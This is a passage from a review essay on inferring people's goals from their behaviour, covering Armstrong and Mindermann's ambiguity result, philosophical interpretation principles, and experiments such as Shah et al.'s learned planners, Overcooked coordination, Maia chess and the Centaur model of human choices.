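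Next, they construct absurd pairs of planner and reward that are hardly more complex than the policy. One sets every reward to zero and uses a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the action with the largest immediate reward. Under the second pair, the commuter is perfectly rational and wants only to do what they already do. If the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long and each of these additions is 100 bits long, the absurd pairs are within a few hundred bits of the simplest possible pair.

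Reversing the signs of both a planner and its reward also adds very little to the length of a program. So if one planner-reward pair correctly describes what a person wants, a pair that describes the person as wanting exactly the opposite is about equally simple.

Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what those people would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and the same person may judge it differently at different times. A pair that settles these questions contains information that isn't in the policy.

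This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. The correct pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, as it probably is for ToMnet's planning agents. A short value iteration program and each agent's rewards for four objects produce its moves on every map, and a planner that ignored rewards would still have to contain this calculation in some form. The argument may also prove too much. Physicists don't conclude that simplicity is useless just because one could describe the history of the universe with a "law" that lists every event.

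Even if this objection succeeds, the problem of reversed signs remains. In the two-road example, the programs for the minimiser and the maximiser are about the same length, and which is slightly shorter depends on the programming language. People are also harder to describe than ToMnet's agents, because nobody programmed them as planners with lists of rewards. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may contain nothing that corresponds to either a planner or a list of rewards.

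Armstrong and Mindermann note that even if an observer forbids planners that ignore or minimise their rewards, one can still build mixtures, which use one absurd planner-reward pair in some situations and a different one in the rest. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

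Looking inside an agent could help identify its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently. She has a hand that only four tens can beat, and she calls. She may want money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the observer would have to know what the program's variables stand for, which is much harder to establish for a brain.

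### How people interpret one another

Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion by thinking about everyday explanations of behaviour. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls the usual method the intentional stance. An observer treats something as a rational agent and works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. The observer then predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires in the light of those beliefs.

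Dennett's observer assumes perfect rationality at first and lowers this standard when necessary. The observer also starts by assuming ordinary desires, such as survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain. Unusual beliefs and desires need a special explanation. Dennett tells of a man who phoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when the answer was no. Dennett thinks people would need some backstory to accept that the man really believed rabbits are birds.

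These defaults would exclude the commuter who always does what they like least. They also make it hard to recognise ordinary mistakes, as Stich (2011) objects in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*. When a neighbourhood boy gives Stich the wrong change at a lemonade stand, Stich supposes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat Stich out of two cents. A perfectly rational agent can't miscalculate, so an observer who assumed perfect rationality couldn't describe the boy's mistake.

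Like the boy, the habitual commuter has an ordinary goal and pursues it badly. But Stich still accepts some restrictions on how people think. He describes Otto, a factory worker who has to order an evacuation whenever a red light flashes. Suppose Otto admits that he saw the light and remembered the rule, but says it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Nobody would accept this excuse, and people would look for a hidden motive. Stich's explanation is that people readily accept mistakes they can imagine making themselves. His objection rules out perfect rationality as a starting assumption but leaves a weaker assumption in place.

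Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that attributing mental states doesn't depend on attributing rationality. A pedestrian might think that a self-driving car wants to avoid hurting people and still expect it to act irrationally at a crossing. This is possible, but the pedestrian would probably have learned what the car wants from knowing why people build cars, not from watching it fail to stop. Datteri adds that an observer might connect an agent's desires to its behaviour by a regular pattern that is neither rational nor irrational. This is a good point against the view that only rationality can connect them. For example, an observer who knew exactly how a commuter forms habits could infer what the commuter had originally wanted. The observer still needs some restriction on the planner, and rationality is the usual one because it applies to so many agents.

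Donald Davidson's principle of charity applies the same reasoning to language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes a theory of meaning, in his sense, as an empirical theory built to explain what speakers say. Suppose a commuter says an unfamiliar word in front of a barrier across the road. The word might mean "closed" if the commuter believes what is plainly visible, but if the commuter could believe anything, it could equally mean "open" or something unrelated to the road. Different pairs of beliefs and meanings can explain the same utterance, much as different pairs of planners and rewards can explain the same behavior.

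Lander University lists two parts of Davidson's principle of charity. Under the principle of coherence, an interpreter looks for logical consistency in the speaker's thought. Under the principle of correspondence, the interpreter takes the speaker to be responding to the same features of the world that the interpreter would respond to in similar circumstances. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that Davidson infers from such constraints that nobody can attribute beliefs correctly without being sensitive to norms of coherence and rationality.

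The philosopher Richard Grandy objected that it is sometimes better to attribute an understandable error to a speaker than a true belief. Suppose the commuter says "closed" about a road that reopened an hour ago. An interpreter who tried to make every statement true would have to give "closed" a new meaning, when the obvious explanation is that the commuter hasn't heard that the road reopened. Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead, under which the interpreter assumes that other people's beliefs and desires are connected in much the same way as the interpreter's own.

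The objection counts more against a rule of attributing as many true beliefs as possible than against Davidson's version, which already allows for the speaker's circumstances. Grandy's principle is still an assumption about how minds work, but it fits the commuter better than perfect rationality does, because most interpreters have habits of their own and could recognise one in somebody else.

### Training a planner on simulated optimal agents

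In the experiment where a network learned a planner and rewards together, Shah and colleagues used random 14-by-14 maps with a positive or negative reward on seven of the squares. Moves sometimes failed and carried the agent sideways.

They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator, the agents whose behaviour the network had to interpret. Six had no random noise:

- an optimal agent
- a naive agent, which gives in to nearby temptations
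- a sophisticated agent, which foresees temptations and avoids them
- a short-sighted agent
- an agent that is overconfident that its moves will succeed
- an agent that is underconfident about this

The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise. Each kind had 8,000 demonstrations, each giving the agent's policy on one map.

The network used one planner for all the maps and a separate table of rewards for each map. Training adjusted the planner and the rewards to reduce errors in predicting the demonstrator's moves. A planner that minimises rewards with their signs reversed would predict the moves just as well, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

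Shah and colleagues' solution was to introduce a rationality assumption through synthetic data. They first trained the planner to reproduce the 7,000 simulated optimal policies. They then held the planner fixed while the network made a first estimate of the demonstrator's rewards, and finally trained the planner and the rewards together on the demonstrations. The planner therefore started from optimal planning but could depart from it to fit a bias.

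Shah and colleagues scored the inferred rewards by finding the best plan under those rewards and measuring how much of the true reward it would earn. Shah explained in an interview with Filan (2020) that randomly chosen rewards would score about zero because the true rewards were fairly symmetric around zero.

The table shows the average score for the six demonstrators without noise, the six with noise and all twelve. The last column shows how often each method correctly predicted the demonstrators' moves after the walls changed but the rewards stayed the same.

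| Method | Reward, no noise | Reward, with noise | Reward, all twelve | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner trained on optimal agents, then fixed | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% | 58.8% |
| Planner trained on Boltzmann agents, then fixed | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% | 59.4% |
| Planner trained on optimal agents, then adjusted with the rewards | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% | 61.2% |
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 69.1% |
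| Planner learned from demonstrations with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Exact planning formula instead of a network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% | 24.1% |

Without the first stage, the inferred rewards were useless for every kind of demonstrator. Adjusting the planner and the rewards alternately instead of together gave 85.0% with the first stage and −3.9% without it.

The network that learned from scratch had to use the same planner on thousands of maps, and Shah and colleagues penalised large weights during training to favour simple planners. These restrictions failed, which supports Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion about simplicity, at least for a network of this kind.

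Letting the planner adapt raised the average score by 19 points over the planner fixed at optimality. Nearly all of this gain came from the noisy demonstrators. For the six demonstrators without noise, five of which had a systematic bias, the average rose only from 86.6% to 87.0%. For the noisy ones, it rose from 47.4% to 85.8%, which is about what the planner that assumed Boltzmann noise from the start scored. The network seems to have learned mainly whether its demonstrators acted at random, and much less about their biases.

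Many biases had little effect on scores in this test, which may be why there was so little to gain. Shah told Filan that a plan's score depended mostly on whether it identified the square with the highest reward. A biased agent that eventually reaches this square reveals it, however odd its route. By the same standard, an observer could score well on the habitual commuter just by working out that the commuter was going to the café.

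### Predicting well and inferring badly

The network that learned from scratch inferred the worst rewards but predicted better than every other method for all twelve demonstrators. For the optimal demonstrator, it scored 72.4%, against 63.6% for the network that started from an optimal planner, and a lead of this size was typical. That starting point probably kept the other network from reaching some combinations of planner and rewards that would have given better predictions.

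The exact planning formula had the opposite result. For the optimal demonstrator, planning with the rewards it inferred earned 98.1% of the available reward, but it predicted only 25.7% of the moves, compared with 20% for guessing among the five actions. The networks' inferred rewards led to less than 90% for the same demonstrator, and Shah and colleagues conclude that learning a bias helped much less than using a network as the planner hurt. But the formula's advantage depended on its assumption being roughly right. For an otherwise optimal agent with Boltzmann noise, its share of the available reward fell to 8.7%.

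A network can learn to predict an agent's moves without assuming that the agent is rational, but it needs some such assumption to infer the agent's goal from behaviour alone. Training on prediction rewards the network only for matching the agent's policy, and an agent that maximises a reward function has the same policy as one that minimises its negative. More data can therefore improve the predictions without helping the network identify the correct goal.

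The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the extreme case, a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The table would be enough to predict all of the person's behaviour, but Christiano considers it an open problem to extract from it even a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. A perfect model of the commuter would predict that the commuter takes the long road every morning. Suggesting a better route requires identifying which parts of the commuter's behaviour are mistakes, and accurate prediction alone doesn't do that.

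This weakens the complaint about inheritance in one respect. A network that has to infer what people want needs some assumption about how wants lead to actions, so it isn't a fault that it got one from its training agents. The complaint has to be that the assumption is wrong, or that nobody has checked whether it fits the people the network will observe. If the network only has to predict movements, it doesn't need the assumption, and any expectation of rationality it inherits is useful only as far as it is true of those people.

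*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its model of the world, including its beliefs about the effects of actions. Several models can fit the same behaviour but imply different actions when circumstances change, so the observer may be able to predict only a set of possible actions, as with the uninformed commuter and the habitual one.

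#### How weak the assumption can be

In the two-road example, it would be enough to assume that people usually take the road they prefer. This excludes the minimiser, but it also excludes the habitual commuter, so the observer would again conclude that the commuter likes the long road.

A better assumption would cover many trips. Suppose the commuter makes twenty trips and takes the shortest route on nineteen of them, even where a slightly longer route has more trees. An observer who assumes only that people choose well on most trips can infer that the commuter wants to walk less, and can treat the walk to the café as a mistake. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption, that a demonstrator plans the same way on similar maps, although they warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

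The observer must also avoid inventing a special preference for every exception. In the interview with Filan, Shah describes someone who wears a seat belt but eats a lot of cake. An observer who assumes perfect rationality can always conclude that this person dislikes violent accidents but doesn't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. Similarly, the commuter might have a special fondness for one road. The nineteen other trips make this less plausible only if the observer assumes that people's preferences are fairly general.

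### Knowing some rewards in advance

Another solution is to give the network some of the agents' rewards. Shah and colleagues tried this with 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. They trained the planner on those, then held it fixed while the network inferred the rewards for the other 1,000.

This method doesn't assume that the agent is rational. If an observer knows that the commuter prefers a short walk to the station and sees them take a long one, it can learn that the commuter plans badly and use this to interpret the walk to the café. But it has to assume that the commuter plans both walks the same way.

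Known rewards raised the average to 89.5% and helped most with temptation. For the noisy naive and sophisticated agents, the inferred rewards earned 98.5% and 98.8%, compared with 75.8% and 77.0% for the network that started from optimal agents. These results are the clearest evidence in the experiment that a network can learn a systematic bias and correct for it. But for overconfident agents, known rewards did worse than the optimal start, both with noise (79.2% against 86.3%) and without it (82.1% against 86.7%). Shah told Filan he had expected known rewards to help much more. Shah and colleagues suggest that this method was at a disadvantage because it didn't start from an optimal planner, and most of the demonstrators were close to optimal.

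Shah also called the method unrealistic, because we don't have a list of real people's rewards. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets should be worth exactly twice as much as one. But this holds only if people value gambles by their expected utility, which is itself a rationality assumption.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using known rewards more directly, by training a network to map behaviour to rewards from examples that include both, without first learning a planner. The network that Doering and colleagues trained on simulated pedestrians is similar, since the simulator supplied each pedestrian's desires and beliefs as labels. Such labels remove the ambiguity between maximisers and minimisers within the training population, but they don't establish that anyone outside it turns desires into actions in the same way. If the network is used on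 real commuters, it will infer their desires and beliefs as if simulated pedestrians had taken their walks.

### What remains open when the planner is fixed

Much of the recent mathematical work assumes a particular planner and asks how precisely behaviour then determines the rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the main result for soft-optimal agents, which follow the Boltzmann formula and expect to keep doing so. If the observer knows how actions change the world and how much the agent discounts the future, behaviour determines the rewards up to a potential, a number Φ(s) that one can assign freely to each state s. Two reward functions r and r′ produce the same behaviour if

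r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the possible next states. The change adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and removes it when the agent leaves.

Suppose the long road to the café passes through a park, there is no discounting, and the park has a potential of 3 while everywhere else has 0. The new rewards add 3 for entering the park and subtract 3 for leaving it. The total reward for the journey stays the same, so no one can tell from the commuter's behaviour which rewards are correct.

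This ambiguity is harmless as long as the roads stay where they are, because both sets of rewards lead to the same plans. But if the council rerouted the long road around the park, an observer that had stored the extra 3 as a reward for setting out on that road would still add it and never subtract it later, so it would overvalue the road by 3. Observing the agent in several different worlds can reduce this risk. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that if the worlds differ in the right way, inferred rewards will transfer to new worlds even when the observer hasn't completely identified the rewards.

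*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about potentials to much more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones. It also allows the rewards to differ in situations that have zero probability under the agent's behaviour, which provides no evidence about them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) removes the remaining ambiguity by imposing a further condition on the rewards. The simplest such condition fixes the reward of one chosen action in advance, so this approach also needs information that behaviour doesn't supply.

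These results make attribution much more precise than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows, but only because they assume a planner, so they don't refute the theorem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) reviews work on how people choose routes and warns that two methods can produce the same policy while giving its rewards different meanings. If the model leaves out something that affects people's choices, the inferred rewards may partly reflect their beliefs or the constraints on them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes a similar point about using the wrong planner. The method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's own. For the habitual commuter, it could return an exact value for trees the commuter doesn't care about.

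## What changes when networks are trained on real people's behaviour

A theory-of-mind network's best prediction is an average over the agents it was trained on, so training it on people instead of simulated agents should replace expectations based on planners with expectations based on how people behave. For example, the network could learn from commuters' walks how many of them keep to an old road, without anyone needing a theory of why they do.

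The cleanest test would train one copy of a network on simulated agents and another on people, then test both on new people. Few studies do exactly this, and most work on networks with ToMnet's three parts has used simulated agents. Sequeira and colleagues wanted ToMCAT to work with human teammates as well as artificial ones, but trained it on simulated cooks. The best evidence comes from networks that do a similar job in games and psychology experiments.

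### Cooks that practise only with themselves

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play the cooking game Overcooked in several ways. Some learned by self-play, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself, so its partner is always as quick as it is and shares its plan. Others trained with a model of how people play. Both kinds used the same network design, so the main difference was the partner. These agents don't output predictions about their partners, but what they learn to do depends on what their partners usually do.

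To model human play, the researchers had pairs of people play in five kitchens. They dropped very poor games, which probably removed some of the worst human mistakes, and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They trained one small network on half of these games to copy the players' moves, and another on the other half to stand in for a person during testing.

With this stand-in, the self-play cooks did far worse than with each other, and the cooks that had practised with the human model did much better. Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of cook. The cook trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play cook (p = .01) and a cook trained in a small population of artificial partners (p < .01). It was ahead in three kitchens and roughly level in the other two. These results leave out 41 games in which people seemed to be testing or obstructing the cook.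 With those games included, the lead over self-play was no longer significant (p = .06).

The researchers also describe their impressions, not measurements, of what the self-play cooks had come to expect. In a kitchen with two pots, these cooks used only one, and would wait there for a person to deliver the soup while the person was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually expected their partner to go round in one particular direction, and kept bumping into people who went the other way. The cook trained with the human model used both pots and often let the person choose the direction.

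These failures have more to do with convention than with rationality. A perfectly rational partner could go round the ring either way, but two copies of the same cook have no reason to prepare for a direction that neither of them takes. Carroll and colleagues mention another convention from the card game Hanabi, where agents trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. A network trained on such agents would mispredict people's behaviour even if people were perfectly rational.

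The human model also moved far more slowly than an optimal partner would. A planner that computed the best joint plan for both cooks assumed its partner would move optimally, so this slowness made it lose much of its score.

The human model may have helped only because it acts more randomly than a self-play cook, which exposes its partner to more situations during training. Carroll and colleagues reply that the cook trained in a population should have had this benefit too, yet it still did badly with people. But that population had only three members, and they concede that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) pursues this idea by varying both partners and kitchens, then tests the resulting cooks with models of people in the original five kitchens.

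About a dozen games per kitchen is also very little data. The copied players sometimes got stuck repeating one action, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same place. In the two kitchens where the copies played worst, practising with them helped little or not at all. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later compared copied players with the original ones in three kitchens, by how many of the soups each player delivered and how many of the onions each put in the pots. The copies did not cover the full range of what people did.

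### Chess players of nine strengths

Chess offers far more data. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine networks, called Maia, to predict a player's next move in games from Lichess, a website where people of all strengths play. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band. The bands ranged from 1100 to 1900, and the average rating on Lichess is 1525. Each band also had a test set of 10,000 other games.

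"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior: Chess as a Model System" compared Maia, a network trained on human games, with two chess programs, each weakened in a standard way. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, and it plays worse if it can't look many moves ahead. Leela learns by self-play, and copies saved early in its training play worse than later ones. Programmers use the same two methods, limited search and unfinished training, to make simulated agents err.

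| Program | Most moves matched in any band | Band where this happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, looking 1 step ahead | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 5 steps | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, 15 steps | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest copy | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest copy | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
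| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Weakening these chess programs, by shortening Stockfish's search or using copies of Leela from early in its training, did not make them play much like weak people. Every version of Stockfish matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones, and the strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every rating. Early copies of Leela matched weak players slightly better than strong ones, but did not match any group well.

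Maia's lead of about 7 points over the best copy of Leela doesn't measure the effect of human data alone, because Maia also chooses its move without searching and sees the last six moves by each player. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that leaving out the search added 5 to 10 points to Maia's accuracy and that including the recent moves added 3. Together these changes could account for the whole lead.

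Comparing the nine Maia networks with one another is fairer, because they share one design and differ only in whose games they were trained on. Each was best at predicting the moves of players rated close to its own band. The network trained on players rated 1900 matched 52.9% of their moves but only 46% of the moves of players rated 1100. This comparison amounts to a default test on nine populations. Given the same position and almost no information about the player, the networks predict different moves because they were trained on different people's games.

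Maia was also better than Leela at predicting people's blunders, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg define as moves that cut the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. They then trained other networks only to predict whether the next move would be a blunder. On a test set in which half the moves were blunders, the best network was right 67.7% of the time when given only the position, and 71.7% when also given the players' ratings, the clock and similar details. For positions that many people had faced, it predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of those people had blundered.

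People's errors in chess therefore cluster in particular positions. Random noise could also produce this clustering, because an agent that moved at random would blunder more often in positions with only one safe move. The study includes no such agent for comparison. Maia's success at predicting which bad move a person will play is stronger evidence against random noise, which would spread the errors over all the equally bad moves.

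### Choices between gambles

An agent that maximises expected money is indifferent between a certain $0 and an even chance of winning or losing $100, but most people take the $0. A network trained on money-maximising agents would therefore have the wrong default expectation of people's choices even in this simple case.

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, collected 242,879 human judgements on 13,006 choices between two gambles, averaging 16 people per choice. They trained networks to predict what share of people would pick each gamble. Their best ordinary network had a mean squared error of 0.0091, so its predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points. Linear regression had an error of 0.0402, or about 20 points.

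In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a network on about 13,000 such problems to look for patterns that psychologists had missed. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that the network captured regularities that none of the 21 existing theories had. The network recovered the S-shaped curve of prospect theory without being given it. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, each further dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. The network also showed that the value people place on an outcome depends on context in ways that no theory had described.

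Oh and Gobet describe similar findings from games. One study used a network trained on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of 4-in-a-row to find systematic failures in a model that explains people's moves by a limited search. Another study used 90,000 decisions in 2,400 small strategic games and found that how cleverly people reason about an opponent varies from game to game more than a model with one fixed level of cleverness allows. Giving every simulated agent the same search depth would leave out this variation.

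### A language model trained on ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover much of psychology with one network. They built their model, Centaur, by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They wrote out each person's session in words, and the training penalised only errors in predicting the person's choices. Centaur keeps Llama's original weights and adds trainable parameters equal to 0.15% of their number, so comparing the two models shows the effect of the added training on a nearly unchanged network.

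On people whose data was left out of training, Centaur's average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for specialised models from psychology. Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, and Llama about 56%. Since Llama had learned from human writing and not from planners, the difference shows how much training on records of choices improves predictions beyond training on text.

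Centaur also predicted people's behaviour better than Llama in experiments outside its training. When researchers replaced the spaceships in a familiar task's story with magic carpets, Centaur's loss was 0.51 and Llama's was 0.63 (lower is better). Centaur had trained on tasks with two options or more than three, and on a version with three options its loss was 0.42 and Llama's was 0.62. On logic questions, which Centaur's training did not include, its loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92.

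One of Binz and colleagues' experiments comes close to a default test. Participants had to predict either what other people would do in simple economic games or what an artificial agent with matching statistics would do. Centaur, simulating a participant, predicted people's choices correctly 64% of the time and the artificial agent's 35% of the time. Real participants had shown the same pattern. Training on human choices had apparently given Centaur expectations specific to people, which failed for the artificial agent.

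#### Predicting the next choice and playing alone

A model can predict someone's next choice well without having learned what makes them change their mind. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swap halfway through. If a player picks the first option 55 times and then the second 45 times, a model that always gives a 95% probability to repeating the last choice has an average loss of 0.08, compared with 0.69 for guessing. But when this model plays the task itself, it switches about once in 20 choices, whatever the rewards are. A model like this would also predict the commuter's ordinary mornings well, but not what happens after a neighbour mentions the short road.

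When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this task alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama adapted more, although it was worse at predicting each next choice. The player being predicted was a simulated learner, so the test gives little evidence about how Centaur predicts people. In a second task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not when it played. In a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur was worse than a specialised model both at predicting people and at playing like them.

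Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur played the exploration task much as people do, based on its total score and its tendency to seek information. Namazova and colleagues instead looked at how often it picked the better option at each point in the game. Centaur could match people on the first two measures but still differ from them on this one.

Other critics suspected that Centaur mostly exploits patterns in a person's past choices and makes little use of the task itself. Oh and Gobet tested this on eight smaller models trained on the same data. When they removed the instructions, the models kept an average of 84% of their advantage over guessing across 27 experiments. When they also replaced what the participants had seen and won with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than guessing. So the models use the details of the task, at least in experiments like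 those in their training. In a few tasks, past choices alone were enough to predict behaviour, which probably explains the critics' suspicion.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, make a different objection, that matching people's choices doesn't show that a model reaches them as people do. They found that language models given a description of one of Centaur's main tasks, without any training on it, came close to Centaur's fit. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur's developers did not compare it with models based on cognitive architectures, which are detailed theories of how memory, perception and reasoning work together. These objections count against Centaur as a theory of the mind. They matter less for a network that only has to predict behaviour, unless the situation changes and two models that fitted the same behaviour make different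 predictions.

#### Learning about one person

None of these studies runs the revision test on someone who keeps making an avoidable mistake. Maia's input includes only the last few moves, so it can't learn from earlier games that a player always mishandles the same kind of position. The models that copy human players in Overcooked have no memory. The real people in that study did revise their expectations. One self-play cook always carried soup by the same route, even if someone was blocking it, and people learned to stay out of its way.

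Centaur is better placed, because it can use everything a person has done in a session. But each person in its training data took part in only one experiment, so it couldn't learn how someone's behaviour in one task relates to their behaviour in another. A description of the person doesn't make up for this. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gave language models details such as a participant's age, nationality, education and diagnoses, and the models' predictions of that person's responses barely changed.

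Some evidence also suggests that changes in people's views are harder to predict than their current views. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the opinions of 54 people about health care, surveillance and zoning. GPT-4o inferred a person's current views with 75% accuracy, but predicted how new information would change them with only 63% accuracy. When some of these people answered the same questions two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 85% of the time on both tasks. The models had no special training on these people, so these results don't establish a limit on how well models could predict change.

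### What planners already get right

Much of what a network learns from rational agents also holds for people. The strongest version of Leela was trained without any human games, but it matched as many as 46% of people's moves in chess, where a position often has thirty or more legal moves. It chose the same move as the Maia networks, which were trained on human games, in 57% to 63% of positions. That is only slightly less than the 65% agreement between the Maia networks trained on the weakest and strongest players. All the programs predicted people more accurately when one move was much better than the rest, since such moves are often obvious, like recapturing a piece.

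The same overlap appears in the cooking game Overcooked. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) observes that people and self-play cooks don't seem to differ much in strategy in the game's simpler kitchens, but they do differ in pace, which is the main difference. People wait on about 55% of steps because the game runs quickly, while a self-play cook never waits. A rational default would therefore predict most people's destinations correctly but not their arrival times.

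A bad model of people can be worse than assuming they are optimal. In simulated tests, Yang and colleagues found that a cook trained by self-play did surprisingly well compared with one that had practised with a poor copy of human play. So human data has to be good or plentiful enough before a model trained on it improves on the planner it replaces.

### Simulated behaviour first, human behaviour afterwards

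Since planners match much of people's behaviour and human data are scarce, researchers often train a network on simulated behaviour first and on people afterwards. Carroll and colleagues did this in four of their five kitchens. Their simulated cooks first trained with copies of themselves, and a human model gradually replaced the copy as partner. Cooks that trained with a competent human model from the start often failed to learn to cook and left the work to their partner. The finished cooks used both pots and adapted to people's routes, so the later training seems to have removed at least some of the expectations formed in self-play.

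Bourgin and colleagues measured this most carefully, by varying the amount of human data while keeping the network the same. They first trained a network on the predictions of a theory called BEAST for about 100,000 pairs of gambles. BEAST combines an estimate of each gamble's expected value with four common tendencies:

- to assume the worst outcome
- to treat all outcomes as equally likely
- to care mainly about whether an outcome is a gain or a loss
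- to avoid immediate regret

They then trained this network on human choices and compared it with one that had started from random weights.

| Share of human training data used | Error without BEAST minus error with it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.023 |
| 25% | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 0.00002 |

With 1% of the data, or about 100 problems, the head start reduced the squared error from 0.039 to 0.016. With all the data, the errors were 0.00947 and 0.00945, so the head start made almost no difference. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the head start, because the researchers drew the human problems from the same set that BEAST had already been run on.

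This is good evidence that enough human data can override what a network learned from simulation. But BEAST is a theory of how people depart from maximising expected value, so a network that starts from it has already learned several human biases. The most direct test of inheritance would first train a network on simulated agents that maximise expected value, then measure how much human data it takes before the network stops predicting that people do the same. Bourgin and colleagues ask whether simpler theories would work as a starting point, but do not test it.

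Yang and colleagues first trained a near-optimal cook by self-play in a huge variety of kitchens, then trained the same network to copy human-like play from 20 games. These games were played by a simulated stand-in for a person, with some settings fitted to human data and others chosen by hand. In five new kitchens, the network came much closer to the stand-in's soup completions and rewards than a network that started from random weights, which never delivered any soup.

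Yet the two networks were almost equally good at predicting the stand-in's moves. Because the stand-in spent most of its time waiting, the network that started from random weights could score well by predicting waiting too often. Prediction error would therefore not reveal a large difference in what the two networks had learned. It could also fail to reveal an expectation of efficiency that remained after the second stage, if that expectation mainly affected predictions of rare but important moves.

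In another version, Yang and colleagues let the human-like games change only the network's last layer, so the earlier layers kept what they had learned from near-optimal play. This slightly improved both prediction and reward compared with changing every layer. The earlier layers' training was apparently useful for describing less skilled play too. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) also starts with simulated agents, learning a range of cooking partners from them and then adjusting those partners with games played by real people.

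Training can also start with human data. A language model learns mainly from human writing before companies train it as an assistant to follow instructions and give correct answers. Binz and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after this second stage on 25.9 million responses by 208,021 people. The second stage made the models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. In one model family, the gap between the original models and those trained to follow instructions grew from 0.02 standard deviations in an early generation to 0.16 in a recent one. More predictable outputs could not fully explain the effect.

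The gap was among the largest in reasoning tasks, where people rely on shortcuts and the training rewards correct answers. This could partly explain why GPT-4o overestimated people's rationality in Liu and colleagues' study of gambles. Training on human choices had the opposite effect. Centaur, which was trained this way, predicted people better than its starting model even on new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations. In both cases, the latest training shifted the predictions towards its own examples.

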